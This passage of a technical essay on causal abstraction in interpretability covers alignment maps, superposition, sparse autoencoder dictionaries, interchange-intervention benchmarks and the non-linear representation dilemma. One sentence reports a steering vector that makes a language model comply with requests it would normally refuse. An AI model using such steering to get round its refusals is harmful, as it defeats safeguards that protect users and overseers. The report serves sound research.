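Such maps are safe because each high-level variable still depends on one cluster, and writing constants to the old cluster corresponds to writing constants to the new one. To show that no other map is always safe, Zaghw and colleagues use the abstraction that discards nothing, where each high-level variable is the full content of one cluster. If this abstraction is still valid after applying T, the content of each old cluster must depend on a single new cluster. Because T is invertible, different contents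 of the new cluster must also correspond to different contents of the old one. T therefore only re-encodes the content within each cluster and rearranges the clusters.

Their example of an unsafe map turns out to be the clinic's ambiguity in another form. The variables X₁ and X₂ are binary, and each is its own cluster. The map is

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂),

where ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If X₁ is W and X₂ is R, the new variables are E and R. The next table shows what happens to "set W to 0" in the new description:

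| W, R before | E, R before | E, R after |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every row, the operation copies R into E. If the patient has not recovered, the chart is wrong exactly when it lists them as recovered. The translated model is still an exact transformation if this copying counts as an intervention. But the copying is not a hard intervention, because the value written to E depends on the current state. The cluster condition also fails, because W = E ⊕ R depends on both new variables and R depends on one of them.

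There are 24 invertible ways to describe the clinic's four states with two binary variables. They fall into three groups, which use W and R, W and E, or R and E. Descriptions in the same group differ only in the order of the variables and which value is labelled 0. The theorem treats these as interchangeable, but not descriptions from different groups. Much of the choice of variables is therefore harmless convention, but how the description divides the system into clusters matters.

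The guarantee covers all abstractions at once, and an unsafe map might still spare a particular one. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with four binary variables in two clusters, {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}. The high-level variables are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄, and the map is

T₊(x) = (x₁ ⊕ x₃, x₂ ⊕ x₃, x₃, x₄).

This mixes x₃ into both members of the first cluster. However, combining those members with ⊕ cancels x₃, so each high-level variable has the same formula as before and still uses only one cluster.

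T₊ preserves only the state map of this abstraction, though Zaghw and colleagues conclude that it preserves the abstraction. Under T₊, an intervention that sets X₁ and X₂ to constants a and b becomes one that sets the first two new variables to a ⊕ y₃ and b ⊕ y₃, where y₃ is the current value of the third. As in the clinic example, this is not a hard intervention. If none of the four variables affects another, one can set the new cluster to constants instead and get the right high-level result. If any does, this substitute needs a separate check.

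A rotation that mixes neurons from different clusters is also outside the safe class. In the clinic example, it creates separate clusters for W and R, but it destroys the separate clusters for h₁ and h₂ in any high-level model that has those as its variables.

### Carrying an edit from one network to another

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the safe class with autoencoders, networks that compress data, then reconstruct it. They generated ten-number observations from two pairs of hidden factors, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). Each autoencoder compressed an observation into two clusters of two numbers each, decoded the clusters separately and added the results. The high-level model contained only s₁ and s₂.

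The researchers trained one reference autoencoder and ten others that could receive edits from it. They kept those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, measured as a share of the variation in the data. The reference and four of the ten qualified. They excluded the other six, which had errors of about 0.10, before trying any edits.

To set s₁ to a new value, they moved the matching cluster in the reference autoencoder to the nearest point that encoded this value. A fitted map then carried the edited cluster to each recipient. They did the same for s₂, making 5,000 edits for each variable, and compared each decoded result with the true observation in which only the edited variable had changed. The error was about 0.007 in the reference and at most 0.012 in the recipients, whose reconstruction error without edits was about 0.008.

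Edits to whole clusters can therefore carry over between networks that arrange the inside of a cluster differently. Zaghw and colleagues describe the experiment as an approximate illustration in a simplified setting. The autoencoders had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and the researchers used the true values of s₁ and s₂ to identify what each cluster encoded. The experiment does not show that the autoencoders form an exact abstraction, or how to discover clusters in a network whose concepts are unknown. It also provides little evidence about networks that learn poorly, since the researchers excluded more than half of the possible recipients for poor learning.

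### Are the units of a network arbitrary?

Defenders of the original cluster condition can reply that a network's units are a privileged description of it, and Jørgensen and colleagues offer some support for this. An intervention map still leaves someone to say which real actions count as the low-level interventions, and answering with an even lower-level model only raises the question again. They argue that neural networks are a rare case where this regress stops. A computer running a network executes its causal model unit by unit, so it is clear what overwriting a neuron means.

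One can also cite processes that act on units separately. The strongest example is the non-linear function applied to each MLP neuron, which gives the neurons a privileged basis, but no such function acts on the residual stream.

The argument from training is weaker. Plain gradient descent does not favor any axes in the residual stream, since rotating the stream only rotates the path that training follows. Adam, a widely used training method, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it depends on the axes. This gives the units a special role in training but does not show that any of them represents a concept.

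Damage can also be local. Pruning a network by deleting neurons is a hard intervention on units, so units are the natural variables for it, and a certificate that has to survive pruning should cover those interventions. But Spirtes' point about drugs applies here too, because other common actions don't target individual units. Steering, for which directions are the natural variables, may change every neuron in a layer, and it can change w without changing r.

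These are good reasons to write the low-level model in terms of units, at least in MLPs, but they don't show that each human concept must have its own group of units. A researcher can keep the units as the low-level variables and include the rotation explicitly in the state map, as long as some state-dependent changes to neurons count as interventions.

The reply also does not help with the link between the AI's world model and the human's, because no wiring diagram determines whether the world model's variables are W and R or E and R. Jørgensen and colleagues expect most applications of causal models to lack a level where interventions are unambiguous. For that link, people would have to choose the variables and say which real actions count as setting them.

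## What happens when concepts overlap and no rotation separates them?

A rotation gave the clinic's network separate clusters because the network encoded W (recovery) and R (the chart) in perpendicular directions. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. A rotation cannot fix this because it doesn't add dimensions. For example, rotating the space of two neurons gives two new coordinates, so three concepts cannot have one each.

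In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions. The concepts' directions must have an overlap that no rotation can change, and a single decoding procedure must recover every concept's value to within a chosen error. Neurons that respond to several concepts are not enough to show superposition. The paper points out that a rotated encoding also has such neurons, and that rotating it back recovers every concept exactly.

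### Why a network would crowd its concepts

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

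The price of crowding is interference. Suppose concept i has value aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, and the activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading concept i means measuring how far h extends along vᵢ, which gives

vᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The first term is the value we want. The second is interference from every other concept present whose direction overlaps with vᵢ.

Interference can be small in spaces with many dimensions because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Sparsity also helps. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, few are present to interfere, and a non-linear function can filter out the little interference that remains.

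In the smallest example from Shi and colleagues, two concepts share one dimension, with h = a₁ − a₂. A positive h means that the first concept is on, and a negative h means that the second is. This reading fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens once in 10,000 inputs if each is independently on in 1% of them. The positive part of h then recovers about 99% of the first concept's variation, and the positive part of −h does the same for the second. The best linear reading recovers only half, however rare the concepts are, so a linear test can miss a concept that a network recovers easily.

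### Two tilted concepts and three crowded ones

Englberger and Dhami use category theory to describe the difference between a rotated encoding and a crowded one. In their framework, a causal model assigns a set of possible values to each variable and another set to each group of variables. Normally, the set for variables A and B together contains every pair of a value of A and a value of B, which mathematicians call a product. This means that setting two variables together is the same as setting each one.

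Their example has two tilted perpendicular concepts, as in the clinic's network. A pair of concept values is no longer literally a pair of neuron values, but pairs of concept values and points in the plane correspond one-to-one. The joint values are therefore a product "up to isomorphism", meaning that they can be converted to pairs of concept values and back without losing information.

In their other example, with three concepts in the plane, each triple of concept values still gives a point, but many triples give the same point. The joint values no longer form a product, and no translation of this kind can make them a product.

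What separates the two cases is the number of concepts, not the angles between them. Suppose the clinic's network instead encoded W along v₁ = (1, 0) and R along v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), which are 120° apart. No rotation separates these concepts exactly, but another invertible linear map does:

W = h₁ + h₂/√3 and R = 2h₂/√3.

An alignment map may be any invertible map, so W and R have separate clusters again. Distributed alignment search (DAS) cannot represent this solution exactly, because it only searches for rotations.

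Now let the human's model include a third variable, A, which is 1 if the patient has another appointment. The network still has two neurons, and it encodes A along v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), so that all three directions are 120° apart. Shi and colleagues analyze the same arrangement:

| Concepts that are on | Reading of W | Reading of R | Reading of A | Readings with negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
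| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| W | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| W and R | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| W, R and A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one concept is on, setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values. If two are on, each appears at half strength. If all three are on, they cancel, and the activations are the same as when none is on. The network then has the same activations for a recovered patient with a correct chart and an appointment as for an ill patient with a correct chart and no appointment, so no state map, however complicated, can be used to determine whether the patient has recovered.

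If the directions were less symmetrical, all eight combinations could have different points. A non-linear map could then separate the concepts, as it can for the encoding h₁ = W + R/10, but an invertible linear map still could not.

### Settings that depend on their order

Overlap also affects what an experimenter can set. Suppose we set a reading by moving the activations along that concept's direction until the reading reaches its target. Starting from zero activations, we set W and R to 1 in both orders:

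| Operation | Activations | Reading of W | Reading of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set W to 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Then set R to 1 | (0.25, 1.30) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Set R to 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Then set W to 1 | (1, 0.87) | 1 | 0.25 |

Setting the second concept always changes the value already set for the first, so the result depends on the order. Hard interventions on different variables commute, so these operations do not form an intervention algebra.

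With only two concepts, we can change W's reading without changing R's by moving the activations perpendicular to R's direction. Adding a third concept rules this out, because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to both v₂ and v₃.

No method can work for all three readings. The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings always do too. Suppose three operations each set a different reading to 1, and they commute, meaning that applying them in any order gives the same result. The last operation applied leaves its reading at 1. Since any of the three could come last, all three readings would have to be 1. They would then add up to 3, which is impossible because they must add up to zero.

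Researchers who steer language models avoid the problem of order by adding vectors instead of setting values. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes that a sum of steering vectors is the same in any order. The concepts still overlap, however, since adding v₁ to the clinic's activations lowers R's reading by 0.5 whether it comes before or after adding v₂.

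One remedy is to remove the overlapping part of the second vector before adding it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) gives the formula

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂·v₁)v₁, for v₁ of length 1.

In the clinic's network, v₂′ is (0, 0.87), and adding it changes R's reading without changing W's. This protects only W's reading, since adding v₁ still changes R's.

How much this matters in a language model depends on how much the vectors overlap. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), the vector that changes the output language was nearly perpendicular to the one that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and combining them worked. Combining language with conciseness was less reliable in later layers, where those two vectors overlap more.

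### Moving to a larger dictionary

If the activations have too few dimensions, one can try to describe them with more. A sparse autoencoder does this with two functions. The encoder turns the activations h into a longer list of numbers f, and the decoder turns the list back into approximate activations ĥ:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ is a non-linear function that sets many of the numbers to zero. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and together these directions form the dictionary. Englberger and Dhami interpret this training as a search for an abstraction of the network in which the concepts form an ordinary product again.

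The simplest such dictionary for the clinic has one entry each for W, R and A. Its encoder takes the three readings and sets the negative ones to zero. Each concept then has its own coordinate, as the cluster condition requires, and the dictionary is exact when at most one concept is on.

But later layers receive activations, not dictionary entries. Suppose we set the entries for W and R to 1 and decode. The activations become v₁ + v₂, and encoding them again gives 0.5 for both entries. The order in which we set the entries no longer matters here, but neither entry stays at 1.

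This happens because the encoder and decoder are not inverses, so Geiger and colleagues' theorem about bijective translations does not apply, and the rewritten network may not be an exact transformation of the original. Researchers often add back whatever the decoder failed to reconstruct. The network then behaves normally when nobody edits an entry, but this does not guarantee that edited entries keep their values.

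Real dictionaries also lose information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small. Increasing the size from 768 entries to 49,152 reduced the mean squared reconstruction error from 2.72 to 1.21, so a dictionary 64 times larger removed just over half of the error.

### Dictionaries can bring the overlap back

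Leask and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries find a unique and complete list of basic concepts. They compared a dictionary of 1,536 entries with one of 768 and found that 657 entries in the larger one had no close match in the smaller. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had lacked some information altogether.

Larger dictionaries have a different problem because they combine concepts in single entries. Imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six entries would cover these, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries could instead give each combination its own entry, with only one active at a time. Training rewards this because it favors fewer active entries.

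The nine-entry dictionary makes causal abstraction harder. The high-level variables "color" and "shape" each need all nine entries, so their clusters overlap completely. Changing a blue square to red means switching one entry off and another on. Which entries these are depends on the current shape, so the change is state-dependent, as it was for the clinic's neurons.

To see whether real dictionaries do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152-entry dictionary. It represented each direction with an average of about four of its 2,304 entries and explained 55% of the variation among the directions. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A high-level variable for "is a scientist" might therefore need the entries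 for many individual scientists.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Different sizes give different variables, so using a dictionary does not determine which variables are right.

### Comparing units, rotations and dictionaries

*MIB* compared these maps by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Some of its hardest tests concern facts about cities. An experimenter might replace the part of a language model's activations for Paris that encodes its country with the corresponding part for another city. The model's answer should change if the question is about the country, but not if it is about the continent or the language. The answer should change in only half of the tests, so replacing all of the activations scores poorly.

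The table gives IIA in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For the coordinates and dictionary entries, a program learned which ones to swap:

| High-level variable | Single coordinates | Rotation (DAS) | Dictionary entries | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question | 73% | 91% | 65% | 68% |
| Continent | 80% | 83% | 72% | 62% |
| Country | 59% | 64% | 57% | 53% |
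| Language | 64% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| Carried 1 in addition | 58% | 65% | 55% | 45% |

The rotations' lead is unsurprising because DAS trains its directions on the high-level model. But dictionary entries also did worse than single coordinates in every row, and slightly worse than swapping everything for the position of the correct answer. So although dictionaries are meant to isolate concepts, a larger one did not help isolate these variables.

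Even the rotations left many errors. They scored only 11 percentage points higher on the country than swapping everything did. Overlapping directions could explain this, but the network may also compute the continent from the country. In that case, changing the country should change the continent too, and the high-level model is wrong to treat them as separate.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces an alternative to dictionaries for researchers who do not know the high-level variables in advance. The method describes activations by local regions instead of one set of directions for the whole space. On the multiple-choice and city tests, it outperformed other methods that do not use the high-level model and often came close to those that do.

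### Does changing one concept leave the others alone?

*MIB* scores one high-level variable at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how each change affected several concepts at once. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

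A simple classifier typically kept improving until it used about ten dictionary entries per concept, but most entries responded to only one concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing an entry would affect only that concept.

They tested this by finding the entry that best matched each value of a concept, such as "positive sentiment", and setting it to five times its highest normal activation. Classifiers on the final layer measured how much each concept changed. The selectivity score is the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on all the others. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder, so the side effects together were usually larger than the intended effect. Some scores in Pythia 70M were above 1, with a maximum of 1.29. Even when a score is below 1, each individual side effect may be smaller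 than the intended effect, because the total covers several values of the other concepts.

Mueller and colleagues then changed two entries at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the entries did not interact, but each still affected several concepts. The clinic's three directions behave the same way. Adding v₁ and v₂ shifts each reading by the sum of their separate shifts, but each vector shifts all three readings.

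Overlapping directions may not fully explain the side effects. Later layers could use a single direction to compute several concepts, so changing it would have side effects even if all the directions were perpendicular. Side effects could also come from setting entries to five times their normal maximum, which pushes the network well outside its usual range. Still, these results show that an entry can reliably indicate one concept even when changing it affects others too.

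### Is interference small enough to ignore?

According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. The clinic's three directions in two dimensions reach this minimum of 1.5, because each of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

A more realistic case is a dictionary of 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. If the directions are as spread out as possible, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.02. If 20 equally strong concepts are active and their overlaps vary randomly in sign, the interference in any one reading is about 9% of a single concept's strength, which a non-linear function could easily filter out.

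Real dictionaries are less tidy. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked with a dictionary of this size and found that its directions did not become nearly perpendicular unless training penalized overlap. They also derived an upper limit on the error that interference causes after someone changes a concept. When the active concepts are independent, the limit is proportional to

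(d − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²),

where μ is the average squared overlap, K is the number of active concepts, σ² is the variance of their strengths and δ is the size of the change. Sparsity keeps K small, but it does nothing about δ. Even with an overlap of only 0.02, setting an entry to five times its normal maximum shifts another reading by a tenth of that maximum.

Miller and colleagues then tried to reduce the overlap by training the dictionary with a penalty. They inserted the dictionary into the middle of Gemma 2 2B and adjusted the model to work with it. In mathematical word problems, they swapped the entry for one first name with the entry for another, in 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the model's solutions with no penalty. With the strongest penalty, this rose to 74.9%, and the model solved about as many problems as before.

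The evidence that the rest of the text was better protected is weaker. The share of the original solution that survived the swap rose only from 76.3% to 77.3%, and it fell under milder penalties. Names don't affect the answer to a problem, so the test did not involve concepts the model needs to calculate it. Because the researchers changed the model to suit the dictionary, the result shows how to build a network with less interference, not how to find separate concepts in an existing one.

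The argument from sparsity also assumes that concepts are rarely active at the same time. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) states the usual version, in which the chance that two rare concepts coincide is proportional to the square of the chance of each. That holds for unrelated concepts, but a patient's recovery and a chart that lists the patient as recovered are closely related, and they nearly always occur together if the clerk is careful.

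Interventions weaken the argument further because sparsity describes the inputs that a network normally receives, while an experimenter can switch on any combination of concepts, including ones that almost never occur. Strong abstraction requires every combination to be possible, but some are impossible in the clinic's plane.

One could instead limit the claim to inputs on which the concepts do not interfere. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes an alignment that works only on some inputs. In a version of GPT-2 small trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", one subspace matched the final answer with an IIA of about 78%, but it worked well mainly on inputs where A and B were not both true, so that the answer depended only on C. In the clinic, the three-entry dictionary is exact whenever at most one concept is on, but this restriction excludes every recovered patient whose chart is correct.

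## Does a map of unlimited power make causal abstraction empty?

Geiger and colleagues accept any invertible map as an alignment map. This allows encodings such as h₁ = W + R/10, where no rotation can separate W (recovery) from R (the chart). Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that accepting any invertible map makes the test far too easy to pass.

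The theorem shows that, under five assumptions, some invertible map makes any algorithm for a task an abstraction of any network that solves the same task. Every interchange intervention then gives the output that the algorithm predicts, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Two algorithms that solve the task in completely different ways would both reach 100%, so this score does not show which of them the network uses.

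The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs of the network, including runs that themselves contain interventions. Researchers normally test alignments by copying values, so the theorem applies to the usual tests even though it does not cover setting the new coordinates to arbitrary numbers.

### The five assumptions

| Assumption | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends | True for text and digital images, but not for inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
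| Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer | Can fail, but seems close to true in practice |
| In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make it the clear winner | Can fail when there are very many answers, but language models seem able to produce nearly all of their vocabulary |
| The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and a spare neuron in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
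| The network solves the task | Reasonable, since researchers seldom look for an algorithm in a network that fails, though a single mistake violates it |

A unit that replaces negative results with zero destroys information, which gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, when its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. They have no such proof for trained networks, but they checked 1,280,000 random inputs in a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Ten repetitions gave the same result.

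### How to build the map

A small version of the clinic shows how the proof works. Suppose a network should flag a patient's chart if it is wrong, meaning that W and R differ. Its last hidden layer has two neurons. The second is always 0, and the output layer flags the chart whenever the first, h₁, is positive:

| Input | W | R | h₁ | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
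| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | −2 | No |

By this layer, the network has already compared W with R, and the output layer uses only the sign of h₁. An algorithm that stores W at this point and compares it with R afterwards therefore describes the network poorly, but a suitable map φ makes it fit perfectly.

The map gives the layer two new coordinates, w and s, each of which alone identifies the whole input. Input A becomes (1, 1), B becomes (2, 2), C becomes (3, 3) and D becomes (4, 4). The state map uses only w, leaving s spare. It sets W to 0 when w is 1 or 2, and to 1 when w is 3 or 4.

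An interchange intervention on W copies w from the source and keeps s from the base. With A as the base and C as the source, the result is (3, 1). No input produces this code, so we can pair it with any activations that are not already in use. The algorithm now has W = 1 from C and R = 0 from A, so it flags the chart. We therefore pair (3, 1) with h₁ = 3, which is positive. Filling in the other codes in the same way gives these values of h₁:

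| | w = 1 (source A) | w = 2 (source B) | w = 3 (source C) | w = 4 (source D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (base A) | −1 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| s = 2 (base B) | 5 | 1 | −4 | −5 |
| s = 3 (base C) | −6 | −7 | 2 | 6 |
| s = 4 (base D) | 7 | 8 | −8 | −2 |

The diagonal contains the network's ordinary activations. We chose the other twelve values to have the right sign. All 16 swaps succeed, compared with only 10 under the best rotation. The same method would work for an algorithm that stores R instead of W, but the table would need different entries.

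The table, not the network, compares the source's W with the base's R. This risk led Li and colleagues to require simple functions.

The full proof has to handle infinitely many inputs. There are more real numbers than inputs on any list, so every ordinary state can have its own value in every coordinate. There are also enough activations for the recombined codes. If some activations make an answer the clear winner, so do all activations close enough to them, and there are more of these activations than codes. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to preserve the information that later variables need. It then extends the map to all remaining activations so that the whole map is invertible.

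The diagonal also shows why the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. When the base and source are the same input, applying φ and then undoing it leaves the activations unchanged, so the map cannot correct a wrong answer. But with n inputs, only n of the n² pairs of base and source lie on the diagonal. If a test uses random pairs from a large set of inputs, a network that fails the task could still have an IIA close to 100%.

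### Three maps on the equality task

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiment on pairs of objects. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are. A program builds the clusters by adding the most helpful neurons one at a time.
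- An orthogonal map is the kind of rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns.
- A reversible network is a non-linear map. It splits the activations in half and adds a learned function of the second half to the first. It then adds a learned function of the new first half to the second. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes both steps, however complicated the functions are.

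| Map | Algorithms that store whether one or both pairs match | Algorithm that stores the first object's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Generally the lowest IIA | About 50% in every layer |
| Orthogonal | IIA drops sharply in the third layer | About 50% in every layer |
| Reversible network | Nearly perfect in every layer | About 50% in every layer |

With orthogonal maps, the results suggest that the network stores the two comparisons early and then combines them. This pattern disappears when the maps are reversible networks, so someone who used only these more powerful maps would have no reason to place the comparisons in one layer rather than another.

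Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. In the first layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. As training progressed, simpler maps reached high scores too.

The low scores for the first object's identity seem to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues attribute these scores to the limited capacity of their reversible networks. With 1,280,000 training examples, IIA was at most 55% even on those examples. With 1,000, it rose above 99% on the training examples, which suggests that the map could memorize a small set but not a large one.

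Distances between activations help explain why the larger set was so hard. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same results on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart. For inputs with different results, the closest were about 0.015 apart, 45 times as far. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The network had almost merged inputs that differed only in the identity of the objects, and a map would have to separate them again. The low score therefore reflects a real property of the network, which an unlimited map would have hidden.

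### When researchers know the right algorithm

For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows for certain which algorithm is right. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained networks to use a particular one. The input was three pairs of objects. The correct answer was "true" if the first and second pairs both matched, or if the second and third pairs both did. Two algorithms give this answer:

- The first stores "pairs 1 and 2 both match" and "pairs 2 and 3 both match", and answers "true" if either holds.
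- The second stores "pair 2 matches" and "pair 1 or pair 3 matches", and answers "true" if both hold.

To build in an algorithm, the researchers assigned 12 neurons in the second layer to each of its variables. They then trained the network's weights until swapping those neurons had the effect that the algorithm predicted. Afterwards, they froze the network and searched for both algorithms in that layer:

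| Algorithm built into the network | IIA for that algorithm, identity or orthogonal map | IIA for the other algorithm, identity or orthogonal map | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| Second | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% for both |

The researchers could identify the built-in algorithm with the simpler maps, but could not distinguish the two algorithms with the reversible network. Because they knew which algorithm was correct, this is stronger evidence against powerful maps than the equality experiment. It supports rotations less strongly, because they had deliberately put each variable in its own neurons, where even the identity map was enough to find it.

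### Names in language models

The same problem occurs in language models. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable for the order of the names. If the giver is named first, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first.

Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. Yet using a reversible network as the map, they found a perfect alignment in untrained models of all four sizes. Among the fully trained models, the alignment was worse in the two smallest. They suggest that late in training the activations of these small models bunch together in a few directions, which makes it harder for the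 map to extract the relevant information.

They also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A reversible network with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before the model was trained. One with four layers did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been largely ignoring context. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

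A failed search for an alignment is hard to interpret in these experiments. For the untrained model with 31 million parameters, the map's error barely fell for thousands of steps, then dropped suddenly after about 6,000. Someone who stopped earlier would have concluded that no alignment existed. In one of five further training runs of the largest model, the researchers found no good alignment even though the model had learned the task. They suspect that they trained the map poorly.

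The most informative test used different names for training the map and for evaluating it. The maps had already succeeded on new sentences with familiar names. With unfamiliar names, even a complex map failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, the reversible network still scored 100%, and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues say in their main discussion that the map fails on new names, but their detailed results show this failure only for the untrained model.

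### Can generalization rescue the method?

Sutter and colleagues themselves call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. Building it requires knowing the activations for every input and the output that every possible swap should give. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. The clinic table has the same weakness, because it has no entry for a fifth input.

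Showing that a map works on new inputs is a good reply to the claim that causal abstraction is always empty, because the theorem does not guarantee success on new inputs. But the result is only informative if those inputs are different enough from the ones used to fit the map. On new sentences with familiar names, the maps worked even in models that had learned nothing.

Success on new names does not prove that the model uses the variable either. A trained model may encode all names in a similar way, and a powerful map could then generalize by comparing the names and working out their order itself. Sutter and colleagues tried unfamiliar names only with the largest model, so their results do not show whether this test would reject the alignments in trained models that cannot do the task.

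No finite set of tests can rule out failure on the next input, as a construction in the discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows. Suppose an algorithm abstracts a model on inputs 1 to n. One can define a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but gives a different answer from the algorithm on input n + 1. The algorithm fits both models on every input tested, so only an assumption about how models behave on new inputs could justify claiming that it abstracts either model beyond those tests.

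### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly if they allow only linear maps, but they can find almost anything if they allow any map. They could trade off a map's simplicity against its accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. A similar debate about classifiers that read concepts from activations produced control tasks and measures of complexity, but no agreed answer.

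A compromise can also affect which algorithm seems right. In networks trained normally on the task with three pairs, orthogonal maps fitted the second algorithm better, especially in later layers. Maps made from small, single-layer reversible networks fitted the first algorithm better. They fitted it almost perfectly, but never fitted the second perfectly in the middle layer. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may start with a simple encoding of the first algorithm's variables and later make it non-linear.

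In the language-model experiment, the researchers are inclined to trust the linear maps, whose scores tracked the model's own learning, but they admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. The researchers advise choosing the kind of map case by case, and using linear maps when there is some reason to expect a linear encoding.

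Some researchers have tried maps between the two extremes. Arad and colleagues describe two non-linear extensions of DAS from their 2025 competition. One contains a small neural network, and they warn that this kind of map is so flexible that its results need further validation. The other only passes each rotated coordinate through a fixed S-shaped function, so it is less expressive and less able to create a variable that the model doesn't have.

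A strict rule would allow only the maps that Zaghw and colleagues proved safe in 2026, which re-encode each cluster's content and then rearrange the variables. Reversing such a map gives another map of the same kind, so any abstraction that exists after the map is applied also existed before. This rule would prevent maps from creating abstractions, but it would also exclude the clinic's rotation.

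### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers had a similar dispute about when a physical system carries out a computation. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton, a machine that moves through a limited set of states by fixed rules. If so, even a rock carries out every such computation, and carrying out the right one cannot be enough for having a mind.

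Putnam's argument relies on the freedom to group physical states. Suppose an automaton alternates between states X and Y, and a rock's exact physical state never repeats:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state of the rock | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
| State of the automaton | X | Y | X | Y |

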